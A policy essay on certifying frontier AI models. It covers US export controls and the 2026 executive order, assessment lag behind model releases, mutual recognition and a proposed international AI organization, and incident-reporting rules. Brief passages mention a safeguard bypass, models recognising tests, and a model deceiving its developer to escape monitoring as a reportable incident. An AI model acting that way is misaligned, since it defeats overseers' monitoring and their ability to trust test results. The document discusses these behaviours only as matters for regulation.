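Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on voluntary cooperation instead. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and it gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners,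 whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later the government used export controls to cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The administration had asked to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

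The White House disputes that this amounts to licensing. One of its officials told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. In the same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two unnamed people said the administration had begun deciding which organisations receive early access.

In August ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on "unspecified criteria". The two well-documented cases support a narrower claim. The government acted against Anthropic's models after their release, and OpenAI agreed to a limited launch. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so its consent is poor evidence that the system is voluntary. The liberal Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation both reached this conclusion. The foundation's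 *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary approval regime in practice.

The system also lacks the first element of certification, a written standard that outsiders can read. An official said in August that the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but it was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Large developers had seen a preview, but most open-source developers had not, according to Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The plan would reportedly exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). A small developer therefore could not check the rules to see whether its model was exempt.

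Some secrecy may be justified, because detailed cyber tests could help attackers, and a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish who decides, how long the review takes, what kinds of danger count and how to appeal. Foreign governments also need this information to understand what an American approval means. Conner asks whether the framework even allows developers to share models with them.

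The June restrictions on Anthropic were not based on any formal test or agreed threshold, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A legal essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a strained basis for the restrictions. The independence of the government's testers was also in doubt in November. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been reporting informally to a White House office at its request, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer that has quarrelled with the administration would have reason to distrust a bad result from such a centre, even if the test was fair.

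Congress could put the government's powers on a clearer footing. The proposals differ in how far they go:

- **Senate draft.** Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would let the government block the most advanced models if it judged them unsafe. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The account comes from Reuters by way of Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In mid-September the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.
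- **American AI Security Act.** Introduced in the House on 18 September, this bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The NSA would assess whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to Mills.
- **S 3952.** This Senate bill would give NIST's AI centre a basis in statute and have it write voluntary testing standards, as Roll Call reported.

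The Senate draft would improve on the current arrangement if the final text sets out criteria and deadlines, because a court cannot easily review a decision made under secret rules. If the text only grants the power to block, developers would gain a right of appeal but still not know how to comply.

### When the model changes before the certificate arrives

A certificate can become misleading soon after the assessor issues it. The US aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. During development, Boeing had increased the power of MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, about fourfold. The safety analysis that Boeing gave the regulator still described the weaker version, *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

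AI developers change their products far more often than aircraft makers do. If a developer releases a new version every two months and a full assessment takes six months, an assessment of version 1 that starts on its release date will finish just as version 4 comes out.

| Date | Version released | State of the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1 | Work on version 1 begins |
| 1 March | 2 | Two months done |
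| 1 May | 3 | Four months done |
| 1 July | 4 | Certificate for version 1 arrives |

By the time version 1 is certified, three newer versions exist, and many customers have probably moved to one of them. The number of newer versions is roughly the assessment time divided by the time between releases, here 6 ÷ 2 = 3.

If the law made developers wait for approval, no customer would use an uncertified version, but every version would reach the public six months late. The assessor would need three teams for this developer, because a new version would arrive every two months and each would take a team six months to assess. A single team could assess only two of the six versions released each year. Cutting the assessment to the executive order's 30 days would solve the timing problem but exclude any test that takes longer.

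Governments can instead change what they certify or how often they assess it.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the developer's process | One certificate covers all four versions | A well-run process can still produce a dangerous model |
| Require a new assessment only after a large change | Minor versions keep the certificate of version 1 | Small changes add up, and a small change can have a large effect |
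| Test every version continuously | Each version has some recent results | Models may recognise the tests, and developers may train for them |

The EU already uses change thresholds. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment are exempt. This exemption suits a medical device that adjusts itself to a hospital's patients within set limits, but it helps little with a new frontier model, because the developer may not know in advance what the model will be able to do.

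Test results are a better threshold than size for frontier models, because a little extra training can add a dangerous skill without making the model larger. Assessors should compare each version with the last one they fully assessed, as with registry entries.

The three remedies work best together. An auditor would certify the developer's process and return every year. Every new version would go through a week of standard tests, some of them secret and regularly replaced, and a marked change in the results would require a full assessment. If two of the year's six versions needed one, the full assessments would take 12 months of a team's time and the short tests about 1.5, for a total of 13.5 months. That is a little over a third of the 36 months needed to fully assess all six. If the threshold were so low that five versions exceeded it, the total would be 31.5 months, which would save very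 little.

A version that exceeds the threshold should not reach the public until assessors have tested it for the most dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons. They could finish the rest of the assessment after release. The certificate should include a fingerprint of the model's weights and lapse if the developer changes them without telling the assessor. Otherwise customers cannot tell whether the certificate on a developer's website still applies to the model on its servers.

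## Making one jurisdiction's approval count in another

A certificate has no automatic force abroad. A German authority can ignore a Canadian or Japanese assessor's verdict unless EU or German law requires the authority to accept it. Governments that want to rely on each other's approvals can choose among five arrangements, listed here by how much control they give up, from least to most.

| Arrangement | Procedure | What must already be similar | Who can withdraw |
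|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Regulators agree what to share and how to protect it; each makes its own decisions | Definitions and confidentiality rules | Either side, at any time |
| Acceptance of foreign test results | An authority approves foreign laboratories and uses their results in its own decision | Test methods; competence of laboratories | The accepting authority |
| Mutual recognition of certificates | Each party names its certifiers, checks the other's, and treats their certificates like its own | Certification procedures, and often the requirements themselves | Either party, usually after notice |
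| Finding of equivalence | One government examines another's rules and supervision and decides that they achieve the same result | The results of regulation, not its wording | The government that made the finding, or its courts |
| Jurisdictional certification | An international body audits each state's system of oversight against a common standard | Minimum standards; ability to enforce them | The body can withdraw a certificate; a state can leave |

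### From shared information to equivalence

Exchanging information, as national AI institutes do in their joint tests, helps regulators but does not reduce companies' compliance work. If a regulator accepts foreign test results, companies do not have to repeat the test, and the regulator still makes its own decision. For example, a German authority could accept Singapore's finding that a model answered 12 of 100 dangerous questions, and then decide that 12 is too many.

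Under mutual recognition, a jurisdiction also leaves the decision to the other, and making this work can take decades. The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 that covered several kinds of product. The EU suspended the part on electrical safety in 2003 because the US workplace-safety agency insisted on approving European electrical laboratories itself. Both sides had strict drug regulators throughout, but the part on drug factory inspections did not start working until 2017, and the US regulator did not finish approving the inspectorates of all 28 EU members until July 2019.

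Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, an assessor from a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of a notified body. Canada and the EU have such an agreement for machinery, toys and electrical goods, and could extend it to AI. That would help a Canadian maker of medical devices more than the Canadian vendor of the hiring tool, because the vendor can do its own assessment. There is almost nothing to recognise yet for frontier models, since neither the EU nor California issues certificates for them.

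Recognizing another jurisdiction's approval need not stop a government from acting in an emergency. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the US regulator that had certified it did.

A finding of equivalence is usually unilateral. Under California's SB 53, for example, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state requirement. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies. SB 53 has no such provision for foreign law.

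A government can also use an equivalence finding as leverage. In June 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse to press Switzerland to accept a wider political agreement, even though Swiss supervision had not worsened. Courts can end an arrangement too. In 2015 and 2020 the EU's highest court struck down successive findings that had let companies send personal data to the United States. A company that relies on an equivalence finding therefore faces both political and legal risk.

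### The proposed International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most complete plan for certifying whole jurisdictions. Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft. The plan covers all AI except systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence, but it concentrates on frontier models.

An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards together with national regulators. It would then audit states against them, asking whether a state had put the standards into law and whether it could reliably enforce them. The state would supervise its own companies. As an illustration, Trager and colleagues suggest that every state should have to license three things:

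- **Frontier models** trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP. Developers would submit details of the training, data and hardware in advance, and the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks.
- **AI companies** that use more than a set amount of compute. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres** with more than, for example, 1,000 specialised chips. Operators would account for every chip, refuse to serve unlicensed developers, and report customers who train frontier models.

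Trager and colleagues gave 10^24 FLOP as an example threshold, which they expected to adjust. It is a tenth of the EU's present threshold and would now cover many models well behind the frontier.

A small state may have no staff who can inspect a data centre. The IAIO could inspect companies in that state at its request, and the state would keep the power to punish them. The state would avoid the cost of building its own technical agency.

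Certification would matter because participating states would ban imports of goods and services whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. Germany would then admit the Canadian vendor's hiring tool, which runs on a Chinese model, only if Canada and China both held certificates. As an optional measure in the basic plan, states could also refuse to export specialised chips, and even models, to uncertified jurisdictions.

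The import ban is too broad as written. Engineers may use an AI model to design a car part or write a few lines of its software, and nothing in the finished part reveals which model they used. Trager and colleagues mention forestry, where auditors follow certified wood through every sale, but concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. A workable ban would cover only models and products that run on them, such as the hiring tool. But a vendor could still use an open model from an uncertified country under another name, unless regulators checked the model's fingerprint against a registry.

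The plan leaves open whether the IAIO should belong to the United Nations and suggests that a small group of states could start it. Its board might reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for the states most advanced in nuclear technology.

### Enforcement as a condition of certification

In most international agreements, punishing a violator is a collective-action problem. Every member gains if somebody stops trading with the violator, but any member that stops loses business, so each prefers to leave it to the others.

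Trager and colleagues would make the import and export restrictions part of the standard. After some lead time, a state would have to write them into its own law to obtain or keep a certificate. A state that went on trading with a violator would lose its own certificate and its access to all the other members. Enforcement would happen by default, and states that wanted to avoid it would have to organise a change in the rules.

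A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose a member earns $10 billion a year from AI trade with the violator and $30 billion from trade with the other members. If it enforces the ban, it loses $10 billion. If it doesn't, it loses $30 billion with probability *p*, the chance that the IAIO really withdraws its certificate. Enforcing pays if

30 × *p* > 10, so *p* > 1/3.

If the violator is the country with the best models, the figures might be reversed. The member would then enforce only if 10 × *p* > 30, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. The rule is therefore strong against small violators but weak against the states that matter most for frontier AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, as they expect that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that reduces the agreement to its weaker form or ends it.

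The value of *p* depends on the IAIO's board. Its members would have to vote to withdraw certificates from friends and trading partners, so some of the old reluctance to punish would return. Making certificates lapse automatically unless auditors confirm that the state enforces the ban would reduce this problem, though the auditors would still need protection from pressure.

Some evidence supports linking agreements to trade. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Trager and colleagues, found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those with trade or finance provisions did best. But governments may accept such provisions mainly where they already agree, so the provisions may not fully explain the better results.

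### Would the bans be legal under trade law?

Trager and colleagues think World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would allow states to restrict trade with uncertified jurisdictions. The rules let a state restrict trade to protect life and health if it does not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism as safety. Separate exceptions cover essential security interests. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also favours rules based on international standards, which the proposed International AI Organization could supply.

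A restriction may also have to pass a necessity test. WTO judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues consider the aim important enough and expect the bans to pass if they effectively reduce the risks from AI.

The weak point in barring models from uncertified countries is that a less restrictive alternative may exist. A careful developer in such a country would be shut out however safe its model was, and could argue that importing states should simply test the model. Those states could reply that tests cannot prove a model lacks a dangerous ability, so they also need a reliable regulator in the developer's country. That argument is good for frontier models but poor for hiring tools, which an importing state can test for bias.

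Starting with a small group could also weaken the legal case. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a dolphin-safe tuna standard was not an international standard, because countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation. IAIO standards would be legally safer if any WTO member could join the organization. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers goods, not services, so it may not apply to a model that customers use over the internet. States also cannot rely on the security exception for everything, because a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review whether the conditions for using the exception were met.

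A state that loses a WTO dispute might not have to change its law soon. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government can appeal against an unfavourable ruling and leave the dispute unresolved.

### Keeping inspections from spreading secrets

International inspectors who learn how a leading developer trains its models could pass that knowledge to a rival state. Trager and colleagues argue that most of them would never learn it, because each government would inspect its own frontier developers and the IAIO would assess only how well the government did so.

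Some secrets could still reach the IAIO through its work on standards. To set a compute threshold, for example, it needs to know how much capability developers can get from a given amount of compute, and a leading developer may have secretly discovered a way to cut the compute needed tenfold. Trager and colleagues note that regulators could estimate efficiency from compute and test scores without seeing the method. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining why, though other states might find the recommendation less convincing.

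Trager and colleagues draw further safeguards from the IAEA, though they do not expect these measures to solve the problem completely. The agency began using national intelligence after its inspectors missed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. It restricted this intelligence to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished breaches.

The firewall protects secrets by making the IAIO rely on the home regulator. Auditors who see only that regulator's procedures and files may not notice if it is lenient towards a national champion. Randomly repeating safety tests on the regulator's premises, as for registry entries, would reduce this risk.

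### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, is the closest precedent for the IAIO. It audits how states oversee aviation but does not certify airlines. Its auditors ask each state a standard set of questions about eight elements of oversight, including aviation law, trained staff, inspections and the correction of safety problems. ICAO publishes each state's score, which is the percentage of applicable questions the state answers satisfactorily.

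The results show how far practice lags behind written rules. In its audits from 2022 to 2024, the average score was 68.67 percent, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. The three weakest elements all require a state to do more than pass a law:

| Element of oversight | Average score, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|
| Resolving safety issues | 57.14% |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 63.07% |
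| Qualified technical staff | 63.21% |
| All elements | 68.67% |

ICAO can close a finding about a missing regulation by reading documents at its headquarters, but it has to visit a state to confirm that inspections really happen. It recently trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish processes that people use from those that exist only on paper. States can also delay audits. In 2025 ICAO carried out 20 audits and related activities and recorded 7 postponements, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). It identified 2,862 failings that year and closed 985, though some of those it closed probably came from earlier audits. Its new head of monitoring wants to explore a time limit on old audit results.

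ICAO leaves punishment to its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) places countries in Category 1 if they meet ICAO's standards and Category 2 if they don't. In 2024 there were 78 countries in Category 1 and five in Category 2 (Broderick, *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program*). Airlines from a Category 1 country can fly to the United States and sell seats jointly with American carriers without limitation (FAA, *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating*, 2024).

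The penalty is milder than a ban. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, the country's airlines could keep their existing US routes but not start new ones, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. Costa Rica was back in Category 1 by April 2025, while Bangladesh and six eastern Caribbean states that share a regulator were in Category 2, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

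In 2015 ICAO found that Thailand's regulator had licensed airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea then blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA downgraded the country to Category 2. Thailand re-examined its airlines and satisfied ICAO in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until 2025. Politics seems to have had limited influence on the American ratings, since the FAA kept even Israel, a close ally, in Category 2 from 2008 to 2012.

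Trager and colleagues report that accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training account for much of the drop. By a broader count, ICAO recorded 85 scheduled-airline accidents on 38 million flights in 2025, or about 2.2 per million flights, down from 95 accidents the year before. AI has no comparable measure, so an IAIO would find it harder to tell whether its audits made anyone safer.

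### Shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has required its members to undergo audits since 2016. Like ICAO, it cannot punish them, but ports can act against their ships. Under the main safety and pollution conventions, a port state must treat ships from countries outside the convention no more favourably than members' ships. This resembles the IAIO's condition on enforcement, because a country cannot exempt its fleet by staying out of the convention.

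Shipowners can register their ships in almost any country, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage. Port inspections reduce the advantage of choosing a lax registry. European authorities and Canada rank registries by how often inspectors have detained their ships over the past three years, and inspect ships with bad records more often. Total losses of large ships fell from more than 200 a year in the early 1990s to 27 in 2024, according to the insurer Allianz, though better navigation and ship design also contributed.

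A port state loses little by detaining one ship, but a state that shut out every AI product from a leading country would lose a great deal. An AI regime could copy the port inspectors by testing a sample of foreign products and blocking only those that fail. It could then rank jurisdictions by their products' test results instead of their paperwork.

Seafarers' licences show how hard it can be to stop recognising another country's approvals when you depend on its workers. In 2000 the IMO listed 71 countries whose documents showed that they were carrying out its training convention, including the Philippines, the largest supplier of officers and crews. From 2006 EU inspectors repeatedly found serious deficiencies in training in the Philippines. The EU threatened to stop recognising the licences, but in 2023 it decided to continue, citing Philippine efforts to improve. About 50,000 Filipino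 captains and officers were working on EU ships at the time. A government whose banks and hospitals depend on one foreign AI model would hesitate in the same way to stop recognising that model's foreign approval.

### Money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, issues 40 recommendations for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. Teams from other countries evaluate each member's laws and judge, under 11 headings, whether they work. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and the worst on a "black list".

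The standard itself requires countries to make their banks take extra care with customers from black-listed countries, and evaluators check that they do. This is the best support for Trager and colleagues' claim about reversing the collective-action problem. The grey list does not formally require such measures, but Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF paper that a grey-listed country's capital inflows still fell by 7.6 percent of its GDP on average.

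The pressure changed laws more than behaviour. Trager and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. But the FATF reported in 2022 that 52 percent of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying a company's real owners, and only 9 percent were identifying them effectively. Nobody knows how much money laundering the lists have prevented, because criminals hide it.

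Politics has shaped some listings. The FATF's first list, in 2000, named 15 countries and territories, none of them a member. The FATF has since grey-listed members, including Turkey and South Africa. After the invasion of Ukraine, it suspended Russia's membership but did not put Russia on its grey or black list, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. In 2019 the European Commission drew up its own list, which included Saudi Arabia and four US territories. EU governments unanimously rejected it after Saudi Arabia and the United States objected.

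### Certificates for secure IT products

The Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. About thirty countries accept one another's certificates under an arrangement that began in 1998. Some members only accept certificates. Those that issue them must first show that their certifiers are competent, and other members re-examine their work periodically. Countries without a frontier developer could join an AI arrangement on similar terms, accepting certificates first and issuing them later if they build the expertise.

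The arrangement saved companies repeated evaluations, but its members later narrowed it. They originally recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of assurance. In 2014 they limited general recognition to the second level, and recognised higher-level certificates only for products tested under detailed requirements they had written together. They had found evaluations at the higher levels hard to compare, a problem shared by the AI institutes that got different scores from the same model.

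When countries recognise each other's certificates, one evaluator's mistake can also spread between them. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in widely used security chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips had Common Criteria certificates, but the flaw let an attacker calculate some secret keys from public ones. Estonia had to suspend the electronic functions of about 760,000 identity cards. An agreement on AI certificates should therefore require the issuing country to warn all the others as soon as it learns of a flaw.

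Mutual recognition for AI should begin with tests on which testers already get comparable results, such as a defined set of cyber tests. Certification of whole jurisdictions could follow, with audits that sample real cases.

### The American licence requirement of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing that a state can restrict access to AI models without any international standard. The order was a Commerce Department licence requirement, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the company had examined the technique and found that it exposed only minor, known software flaws.

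Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security. Commerce gave two legal grounds: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

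According to Mayer Brown, Commerce took two new steps when it treated the model itself as controlled technology and use over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. In the letter, it assumed it already had the power over remote access that a bill in Congress would give it. S&P Global (2026) reported that there was no review by other agencies and that the head of export controls told Congress the law did not require one.

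The requirement lasted 18 days:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign access to both models |
| 26 June | Exemption for Mythos 5 only, covering named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's |
| 30 June | Requirement withdrawn for both models |

Commerce lifted the requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department can reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but there was no sign by early December that it had. No court has decided whether the order was lawful, because a customer that sued dropped its case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export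 Controls in Law360*).

The episode shows that the developer of a hosted model can enforce export controls on it. A single letter led Anthropic to stop exports within hours, though it also cut off Americans because it could not separate them from foreigners at short notice. A letter would not have worked for an open model, which cannot be recalled once released.

It also shows that export control without a shared standard lacks a way for allies to earn an exemption through good oversight of AI. The requirement covered every foreign person, whatever their country, and the partial exemption went to named organisations, not to countries. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and called for more European AI, according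 to Sobhan. Under the IAIO plan, by contrast, a state would know in advance what it had to do to keep its access.

Chips are easier to stop at a border than models, but companies can also rent them remotely. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses such rentals. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on chip speed. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, close to the 1,000 chips at which Trager and colleagues suggested licensing data centres.

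The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. The stated reason is the risk that chips will be diverted, not weak oversight of AI. Brazil is on the list even though it has the most binding AI provisions after the EU in the study by Schwab and colleagues. The rule removed most of a January 2025 regulation on AI exports, including its control on model weights.

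The United States could give other countries a reason to improve their AI oversight by granting easier chip licences to those whose oversight passes an outside audit. It could try this with a few allies before any international organisation exists, provided it published the criteria and accepted the auditors' findings even when they were inconvenient.

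## Reporting incidents across borders

A model can cause harm after it has passed every test and received every certificate. The government that approved the model can warn other governments only if someone tells it about the harm. Serious AI incidents still become known mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, according to The Future Society's account of its December 2025 roundtable. The EU, several US states and China require reports in some cases, but they define reportable incidents differently.

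### What a reporting duty has to settle

Schwab and colleagues describe a reporting duty as a chain of four parts: an event that triggers it, an authority that receives the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Authorities cannot enforce a duty that lacks any one of these. For example, if a company only has to report "promptly", there is no date on which it has clearly broken the rule. To work across borders, the duty must also specify who reports, in what form, and whether the authority may share the report with another government.

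Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of incident report in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in EU law, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no reporting duty.

The table below compares the rules that matter most for frontier developers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the European and Californian definitions in full, and the accounting firm KPMG compares the three US states' rules.

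| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Supplier of a high-risk system, to the national authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
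| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same definition | Developer of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | The same definition, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers that signed the code, to the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days as above; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
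| New York, RAISE Act | California's definition | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | A "critical safety incident", defined much as in California | Frontier developer; the state's emergency management agency administers the law | No report due before 1 January 2027 |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content | Provider of the service, to the relevant authorities | No fixed period |
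| China, cybersecurity incident measures (2025) | A network incident rated "relatively major" or worse, whether or not it involves AI | Network operator, to its sector regulator and the police, or to the provincial internet regulator | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

Article 73 probably covers no systems yet, because the EU has postponed until December 2027 the rules that define high-risk systems. China's rules require the fastest reporting, but officials wrote them for illegal content and network failures. If a Chinese model deceived its developer without producing illegal content or damaging a network, those rules would not require a report.

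Most of these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly has longer after an incident to report it than a careful competitor does.

### Where the EU and California differ

In April 2026, Gomez, Ball and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU's rules in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* and found that the two regimes start from different categories of harm. If a chatbot contributes to one user's suicide, the EU's definition may cover it because a person has died. In California it would count only if the death also involved stolen weights, loss of control or harm on the catastrophic scale described earlier. Conversely, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable in California before anyone is hurt, but the EU's definition requires actual harm.

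Reporting rules that wait for harm work poorly when a model's weights are stolen. In California, a theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it results in death or injury. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and the developer cannot see what the thief does with it. The EU's code is better here because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

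Neither regime has a way to add up small incidents. Suppose a chatbot persuades 400 people in ten countries to stop taking their medicine, and each becomes mildly ill. No single case is serious enough to report, and neither law specifies how many related cases, or over what period, would count as one incident. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report, but Gomez and colleagues point out that the report's anonymised totals will be of little use for finding patterns.

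Neither regime requires developers to report a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The EU's code asks for information about near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident. The developer can leave this information for a later update, or for the final report up to 60 days after the matter is resolved. The AI Office may learn of a near miss sooner if the developer updates its safety framework, but the developer decides whether the event is important enough to justify an update.

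Whether harm is irreversible matters in EU law only for critical infrastructure, and it does not matter in SB 53. Gomez and colleagues think an incident below the normal threshold should still be reported to other governments if its effects could be permanent and cross a border.

They propose three changes:

- Some events should trigger a report before any harm occurs, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, theft of a dangerous model's weights, or a model's escape from its developer's control.
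- Authorities should group smaller incidents that share a cause and happen within a set period.
- Legal phrases such as "infringement of obligations" should have measurable equivalents that staff can apply under pressure.

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten documented incidents and variations of them. The tests exposed gaps in the laws but could not show how many false alarms the criteria would produce in daily use. They also left governments to choose the numerical thresholds. Schwab and colleagues later found the same gaps in their twenty jurisdictions, but this confirmation is not fully independent because Josephine Schwab worked on both papers.

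### A common form for reports

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It lists 29 items that a report can contain, seven of them mandatory. The items cover the incident itself, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and its task. The OECD intended the framework as a benchmark that any country or industry could use.

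The framework uses the OECD's own definition of an AI incident, an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The definition covers types of harm similar to the EU's but sets a lower threshold. For example, a disruption of critical infrastructure need not be serious or irreversible. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard".

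If governments adopted the framework, a developer could fill in one form for several authorities, and officials could compare reports without translating the categories. An authority could also search foreign reports for the same model or failure, and so could find the 400 patients in the example above. The European Commission wrote in its September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 that it would align with the OECD's work "wherever possible". That guidance covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models, which have a separate Commission template.

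A common form would not settle which incidents developers must report, how soon, or to whom. California could adopt all 29 items and still receive no report of an incident that hurt nobody. China is not an OECD member, so its regulators would have to choose to use a form they did not help write. The form is still the easiest part to agree on, because a government can adopt it without changing who must report.

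### What the incident counts measure

The public AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. That is a rise of 55 percent. The OECD's monitor, which searches news reports, shows an even sharper increase since January 2025.

These counts depend on how many harmful events happen and on what share of them people notice, write about and submit. Suppose 11,650 harmful events happened in both 2024 and 2025. If the database recorded 2 percent of them in the first year and 3.1 percent in the second, its count would rise from 233 to about 361. The number of people using AI also grew, so total harm could rise even if each use became safer.

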